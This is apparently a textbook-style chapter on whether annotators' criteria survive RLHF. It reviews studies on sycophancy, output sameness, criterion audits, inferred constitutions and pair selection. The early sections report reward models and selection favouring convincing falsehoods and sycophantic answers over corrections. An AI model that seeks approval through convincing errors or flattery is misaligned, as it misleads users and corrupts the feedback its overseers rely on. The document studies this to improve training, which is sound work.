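Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are correct, 10 are wrong and clumsily argued, and 10 are wrong but convincing. Annotators accept every correct answer and reject 80% of the clumsy errors but only 40% of the convincing ones. The next model trains on the accepted answers: 80 correct ones, 2 clumsy errors and 6 convincing errors. If its answers follow the same mix, its error rate falls from 20% to 9%, but three-quarters of its errors are convincing, up from half. Annotators will then catch only 50% of the errors in the next round, down from 60%.

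Sharma and colleagues tested how reliably people and a reward model prefer truthful answers to convincing false ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with it and used a reward model to pick the best. They then compared this answer with two truthful ones, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation.

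Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates how much the model favors falsehood, because the bare correction was also less informative and the falsehood was the best of thousands. In a fairer comparison, with a correction that included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the truth higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

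Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each of the falsehoods with its explained correction. They too usually chose the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The workers hadn't written the prompts and had no reason to defend the mistaken belief, so it is unlikely that they chose falsehoods because they wanted to hear agreement. They probably couldn't tell which answer was right. If so, collecting more labels from the same kind of annotator would not solve the problem, although letting them look things up might.

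Selection with the reward model still made answers more truthful overall. In a further test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt, and Claude 2's reward model chose the one it scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would still have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, apparently because the model wrote no truthful answer to some prompts.

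These tests used finished reward models and fixed sets of answers. They show that convincing errors can win, but not that a model makes more of them after each round. To show an increase, a developer would have to check each round's answers against the facts and record the errors that annotators missed.

### Sameness

Variety differs from the other traits because it is a property of a set of outputs. An annotator comparing two answers to one prompt can prefer the longer or more flattering one, but can't choose a model that would give a different answer next time. Outputs can become more alike even if annotators don't prefer sameness, because selection for almost any trait reduces variety, as shown earlier in the mathematics of repeated selection.

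Annotators could also favour sameness directly by preferring text that sounds familiar. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the starting model writes one 60% of the time because its wording is more common. Annotators score each answer by its quality plus 0.1 times the logarithm of its starting probability. Under the standard objective, the optimal policy then raises each starting probability to the power $1 + 0.1/\beta$ and rescales. The familiar answer's share rises to 69% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 99% when $\beta$ is 0.01. Annotators would again be mistaking a trait for quality, unless they value familiar wording because it is easier to read.

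Qiu and colleagues measured how similar models' answers were to 279 open-ended prompts, using at least 30 answers per model for each prompt. They compared the answers on 25 measures, including meaning, vocabulary, formatting and how answers open and close. Models became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026. The differences between one model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of those.

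Over the same period, differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. Whether models' answers became more alike in meaning depended on the method of comparison. A common method turns each whole answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it showed different models' answers moving 10% closer together. When the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, which agreed better with people's judgements of meaning, the answers moved 9.6% further apart.

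These comparisons are between product generations, so new pretraining data, different supervised examples or design changes could all explain the trends. Qiu and colleagues therefore also compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. Many of each model's characteristic habits of formatting, opening and closing appeared during supervised training, before any preference labels were used, so they seem to have started with the examples developers chose rather than with annotators' preferences.

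Preference training then brought the two models closer together in meaning. On the whole-answer measure, the distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised training to 0.172 after DPO, then only slightly further, to 0.164, after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. This suggests that preference training is a cause of convergence, though with only two models, the cause could instead be that their preference data were similar. Later training also increased some of their differences in headings, openings and closings.

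A fall in variety may not hurt users, since some of the missing answers may have been bad. Qiu and colleagues cite a finding by Shypula and colleagues that a model's outputs can become less varied overall without the high-quality ones becoming less varied. Measuring variety only among answers that annotators would accept would help distinguish the loss of good answers from the removal of poor ones.

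## Measuring and preserving the criteria

A criterion survives training if the trained system chooses as the annotators do between answers that differ only in that criterion. To test whether our annotator's half-point for brevity survives, a developer needs pairs of answers that are equally correct and clear but differ in length. The annotator picks the shorter answer in 62% of such pairs, so a system that has kept her criterion should pick it about as often.

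Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. Suppose one test pair in twenty differs only in length. A reward model that ignores length will match half of her choices on those pairs, while the best possible model would match 62%. That lowers its overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 test pairs the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Even a reward model that had learned to prefer the longer answer would lose only 1.2 points.

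### An audit with invented numbers

Say that annotators follow a criterion in 90% of the test pairs, the reward model in 80% and the policy's outputs in 60%. (All the figures in this audit are invented.) Someone who ignored the criterion would follow it 50% of the time by chance, so what counts is the distance above 50%. If $a$ is the annotators' rate and $s$ is the system's, the share of the signal that survives is

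$$\frac{s - 0.5}{a - 0.5}.$$

The annotators score 40 points above chance, the reward model 30 and the policy 10. So the reward model retains 75% of the annotators' signal, and the policy retains 25% of it.

The three rates have to be on the same scale. For the reward model, the developer can average the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the model gives to the favoured answers, so that a perfect fit to the annotators would also score 90%. Counting how often the favoured answer gets the higher score would be misleading, because a reward model that preferred that answer only slightly on every pair would score 100%.

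To test the trained policy, the developer can sample its answers to prompts on which the starting model showed the favoured feature half the time, and count how often the feature appears. Comparing the policy's probabilities for two fixed answers would be quicker, but longer texts are usually less probable, so almost any policy would appear to favour short answers.

Repeating the audit in each round helps to locate a loss:

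| Round | Annotators | Reward model | Policy | Signal left in reward model | Signal left in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 52% | 75% | 5% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | 52% | 75% | 10% |

In round 2, the annotators' and reward model's rates have not changed, so the new loss arises in policy training. The developer should check whether the policy still writes answers with the favoured feature often enough for training to reward them. Collecting more labels would probably not help. If the reward model's rate had fallen instead, the cause would be the labels, the filtering or the reward model's fit. Auditing the labels before and after filtering would narrow down the cause.

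In round 3, the annotators themselves follow the criterion less often. The reward model does too, although it still retains 75% of the weaker signal in their labels. Repeating earlier comparisons without telling the annotators can help show whether their criteria have drifted.

### Where the audit misleads

The ratio in the last column doubles between rounds 2 and 3 only because the annotators' rate fell; the policy didn't change. A developer who tracked only the ratio would report an improvement, so reports should include the raw rates as well.

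The ratio can also exceed 100%, because a small $\beta$ exaggerates mild preferences. If a policy starts out writing short and long answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, our annotator's half-point preference for brevity would lead it to write short answers 99% of the time. The ratio would then be about 400%.

Weak criteria are the hardest to audit and probably the most likely to be lost. If annotators follow a criterion 62% of the time and the policy follows it 56% of the time, the policy retains half the signal, measured as the excess over 50% chance. With 400 observations of each, both rates have a margin of error of about five points. If the errors fall in opposite directions, the estimate of retained signal could be below 10% or above 150%.

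Pairs that differ in only one criterion don't test trade-offs directly. A system that gave 1 point for correctness and 2 for clarity would still prefer the correct answer when only correctness differed, and the clear answer when only clarity differed. But it would choose wrongly on most leap-year pairs, where the two conflict, so the audit also needs some pairs in which the criteria conflict.

Changing one feature alone can also be hard. Cutting an answer from 200 words to 100 usually removes some detail, so annotators may reject the short version because of the lost detail, not the length. People should check the edited pairs before anyone uses them.

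### Recovering a list of criteria from choices

A developer can audit only the criteria that somebody has thought of. Some researchers therefore try to recover a list from the choices themselves.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) infer written principles from human preference labels. This reverses Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a given list of principles. They show a language model each pair of answers with its label and ask for principles that could explain the choice. They group similar principles, keep one from each group, and have the model use each one to predict the dataset's labels. They keep the principles that give more correct predictions than wrong ones, and the best few form the "constitution". To test it, they have a language model judge new pairs using only the constitution and count how often its choices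 match the human labels.

Constitutions were derived from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each judged by four people, and tested on another 65. GPT-4o matched the majority judgment about as often with a constitution as without one. GPT-4o already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so this result is weak evidence about how well the constitutions captured them.

Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels and derived a new constitution from them. With it, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels, compared with 27% without a constitution. When they used 324 pairs to derive the constitution and another 324 to test it, the figures were 61% and 34%. However, reversing the judgements GPT-4o made without a constitution would have matched about 73% of the labels in the first test and 66% in the second, so the written principles captured only part of a very simple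 pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the score depends on both the principles and the judge's ability to follow them.

They also wrote constitutions for two individual Chatbot Arena voters and for two regional groups in PRISM. Each constitution fitted its own voter or group better than the other. But the voters had supplied only 9 and 12 votes and the groups 30 and 80 pairs, so the researchers tested each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it. The results can suggest explanations, such as one group's liking for concise answers, but can't show that those explanations predict new choices.

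By default, the method discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the pairs. This keeps the list general, but it removes the kind of criterion that is most important to find in an audit. If annotators cared a great deal about cited sources in medical answers, but only 5% of the pairs were medical, the constitution would not include that criterion.

### Features that vary and features that people choose

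In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that preference labels combine: which features differ between the two answers, and which of those differences people reward. They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

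Even without labels, the features show what a dataset could measure. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model instructed to write answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content. A developer can therefore check that the pairs differ in the features of interest before paying annotators.

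With labels added, the researchers found large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
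| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Across seven datasets, the short list of named features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A reward model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.766. The researchers calculate that the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The rest may include criteria that matter in only a few pairs. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) similarly reports that a fairly small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. Such a set is useful for summarising a dataset, but the summary may omit a minor criterion.

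Correctness is missing for a different reason. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and code, partly because their numerical representation of the text is unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their method could plausibly find our annotator's preference for clarity, but probably not the 2 points she gives for correctness, her most important criterion.

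Knowing what a dataset rewards also lets a developer change it. On Chatbot Arena, voters often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere. This is a sensible repair if the developer wants a safe model, but by the definition of survival it removes a criterion that the voters applied.

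### When criteria conflict

Even a complete list of criteria doesn't settle which should prevail when they conflict. Someone with a headache might get the answers "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". An annotator instructed both to be helpful and to refer people to experts has to choose between these answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls the annotator's freedom to choose "discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges, and proposes ways to measure it.

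They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better followed each one. The answer pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. In 80% to 85% of pairs, either the principles that applied all favoured the same answer or no principle favoured either. In the other 15% to 20%, principles conflicted. From these conflicts, they calculated how often the human choice agreed with each principle over each of the others, then gave every principle a priority score similar to a chess rating. In Anthropic's data, rejecting cruelty ranked near the top and being helpful near the bottom, as expected from labels about harm.

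When the principles agreed, human annotators chose against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of these choices will be mistakes, but others may follow a criterion that isn't among the 21, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some answers, so Buyl and colleagues' description of them as arbitrary is too strong. Reward models trained on Anthropic's labels went against the consensus less often than the annotators, in 21% to 23% of cases, perhaps because random mistakes partly cancel out in training.

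Comparing priorities is close to auditing trade-offs. The researchers ranked the principles for each system and calculated the share of principle pairs that the system ordered differently from the human labels. Unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs.

| System | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14% | 16% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 21% | 16% |
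| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 44% | 48% |

The best reward model on Anthropic's data reversed about 30 of the 210 pairs of principles, so it preserved most of the ordering. RLHF brought neither language model closer to the human ordering. The small increases are within the margin of error, since the standard errors are about four to eight points.

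Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a language model. They may be right, but they asked each model which of two answers was better, whereas RLHF had trained it to write answers. Their results therefore can't establish the conclusion for the answers people receive. Llama-3 also went against unanimous principles in about two-thirds of cases on Anthropic's data, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at the comparison task. A better test would use prompts on which two principles conflict and check which one the model's own answers follow.

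The measure also counts every reversal equally, even though swapping two principles that people weigh almost the same matters much less than putting helpfulness above the rejection of cruelty.

### A fitted explanation and the annotator's reason

None of these methods shows why annotators made their choices. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match the labels without any annotator having used it. Some of their constitutions for AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which few people would consciously adopt.

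In the table of features, for example, annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject responses that mention sustainability. They seem to have rejected these responses for being off topic. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to mark down sustainability even when a user has asked about it. To find out whether annotators dislike sustainability or irrelevance, a developer would need pairs that differ only in whether they mention sustainability, some with prompts about the environment and some without.

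People's own explanations provide a partial check. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their preferences in writing, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method found active in the same pairs. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. Stated reasons and fitted features are therefore related, but much of the agreement would be expected by chance. A match also shows only that the annotator mentioned a difference between the answers, and people can't always say why they preferred one.

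### Asking annotators for more than a choice

The easiest addition is to ask annotators to grade how much better the chosen answer is. Our annotator picks the correct answer 88% of the time when only correctness differs, and the short one 62% of the time when only length differs. From choices alone, a developer would need 20 to 30 labels on one kind of pair to be fairly sure which rate applied. If the annotator could reliably mark the correct answer as "much better" and the short one as "slightly better", a few labels would be enough. But people use such scales differently, and the extra information is lost if the developer drops the grades before training, as Bai and colleagues did.

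Collecting a separate judgement for each criterion preserves information that is lost when annotators make only one overall choice. PKU-SafeRLHF labels which answer is preferred overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues derived priorities among principles from each set of labels. The helpfulness labels ordered 26% of the pairs of principles differently from the overall labels, and the safety labels ordered 32% differently, so neither set was interchangeable with the overall labels. However, separate labels require annotators to answer more questions and someone to choose the criteria in advance. They also don't show how an annotator would trade one criterion for another, so the developer still needs the overall choice.

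A written or selected reason can point to a criterion nobody had listed. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks people to say which example and which features they prefer, and to describe their preferences in words. In its example of foraging for mushrooms, someone who mentions colour and shape probably doesn't care about weight. That inference is reasonable if people mention everything they care about, but a hurried annotator who writes "more accurate" may care about brevity too.

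Instead of starting with a blank box, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, show people what a preference model would infer from their choice and let them correct it. A language model first proposes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as how private an action is or how emotional a film is. After each choice, the participant sees a few statements about what she seems to like, which she can accept, remove or change. The model then looks for weights $\theta$ that fit her choices while staying close to the weights $\bar\theta$ that her corrections suggest. It does this by adding

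$$\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

to the usual loss, along with a penalty on large weights. The constant $\mu$ sets how much her corrections count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The model predicted held-out choices better when restricted to the named dimensions than when restricted to random ones, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. This is better evidence for stated reasons than a match with fitted features, because the corrections helped predict choices the model hadn't seen. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves, but this may be because they helped write them.

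The experiments didn't include choices between chatbot answers, which may be harder to capture. The named dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language models' answers. Much of the missing variation may not matter to people, but the lower figure is some reason to expect that a short list will miss more for chatbot answers.

Researchers can also record how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that the three people judging each pair had to move the mouse over words to see them. They reread some part of the text in 54% of cases, most often the answer they later chose. Annotators who reread answers agreed with one another more, while long reading times and frequent movement back and forth were associated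 with lower agreement.

Annotators also tended to skip the ends of answers. If our annotator never uncovers the last paragraph, an error there can't affect her choice, so her label shouldn't count as evidence that she tolerates errors. An ordinary label doesn't record whether she uncovered the error. Reading traces can therefore help a developer decide which labels carry information about correctness, though they don't show what she thought of the words she read. The method needs a special interface, and participants received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or about 30 cents a judgement.

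It isn't clear that asking annotators for more information, such as ratings instead of choices, makes their answers less reliable. De Langis and colleagues cite one finding that choices vary less between annotators than ratings do, and a more recent one that the two are about equally reliable.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also learn more from ordinary choices by showing people better pairs of answers. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note that answers are cheap to generate but expensive to label. They propose generating many answers to each prompt and then calculating, before any labelling, which pairs would most improve a policy trained with DPO.

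For a score that is a weighted sum of features, let $g$ be the difference in features between two answers, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $gg^\top$ over the chosen pairs. Under the paper's assumptions, and with enough labels, the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible one is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and the matrix $I$ records how much an error in each direction would harm the policy.

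Suppose the only criteria are correctness and clarity, and errors in either weight do equal harm. In some pairs, one answer is both more correct and clearer, so $g$ is $(1, 1)$. In the rest, as with the leap-year pair, the criteria conflict and $g$ is $(1, -1)$. The trace is 2 if half the pairs are conflicts, 5.6 if a tenth are, and 50.5 if one in a hundred is. In the last case, the developer would need about 25 times as many labels as in the first to get an equally good policy. With no conflicts, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and no number of labels can separate the two weights.

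Han and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with GPT-2-large. They chose either 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts or one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. In both cases, the policy gained more reward for a given distance from the starting model than one trained on arbitrary pairs. They also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a selection of half or more of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones more often than it preferred those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. These tests measure the policy's quality, so they don't show whether the method preserved any particular criterion better.

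Other methods choose later pairs only after the first labels are in. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapt the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, favours pairs whose predicted outcome is close to 50–50. In a simulation with 100 items, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons to estimate the items' values as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model did with more than 17,500 random ones, a reduction of about 86%. However, the method adds waiting time, because annotators must finish each round before it can pick the next pairs.

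Each simulated item had a single hidden score, so there were no criteria to recover. A close vote also isn't always evidence about criteria, since two nearly identical answers would split the vote evenly however the annotators weighted the criteria.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, instead estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each comparison. In a numerical test, their method needed the fewest comparisons when it gave equal weight to uncertain pairs and to pairs of strong candidates. They note that Christiano and colleagues had already selected pairs by the disagreement among several reward models and found that this worsened performance on some tasks. Uncertainty is a useful guide only if the reward model's estimates of it are accurate.

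Efficient selection can even work against a minor criterion. In Han and colleagues' formula, the matrix $I$ gives little weight to features that hardly vary across the policy's answers. If nearly all of those answers are long, the method will tend to select few pairs that test brevity, although brevity may be the criterion most at risk. A developer who wants to preserve this criterion would have to reserve some labels for pairs that differ only in length, and keep some of those pairs out of training for the next audit.
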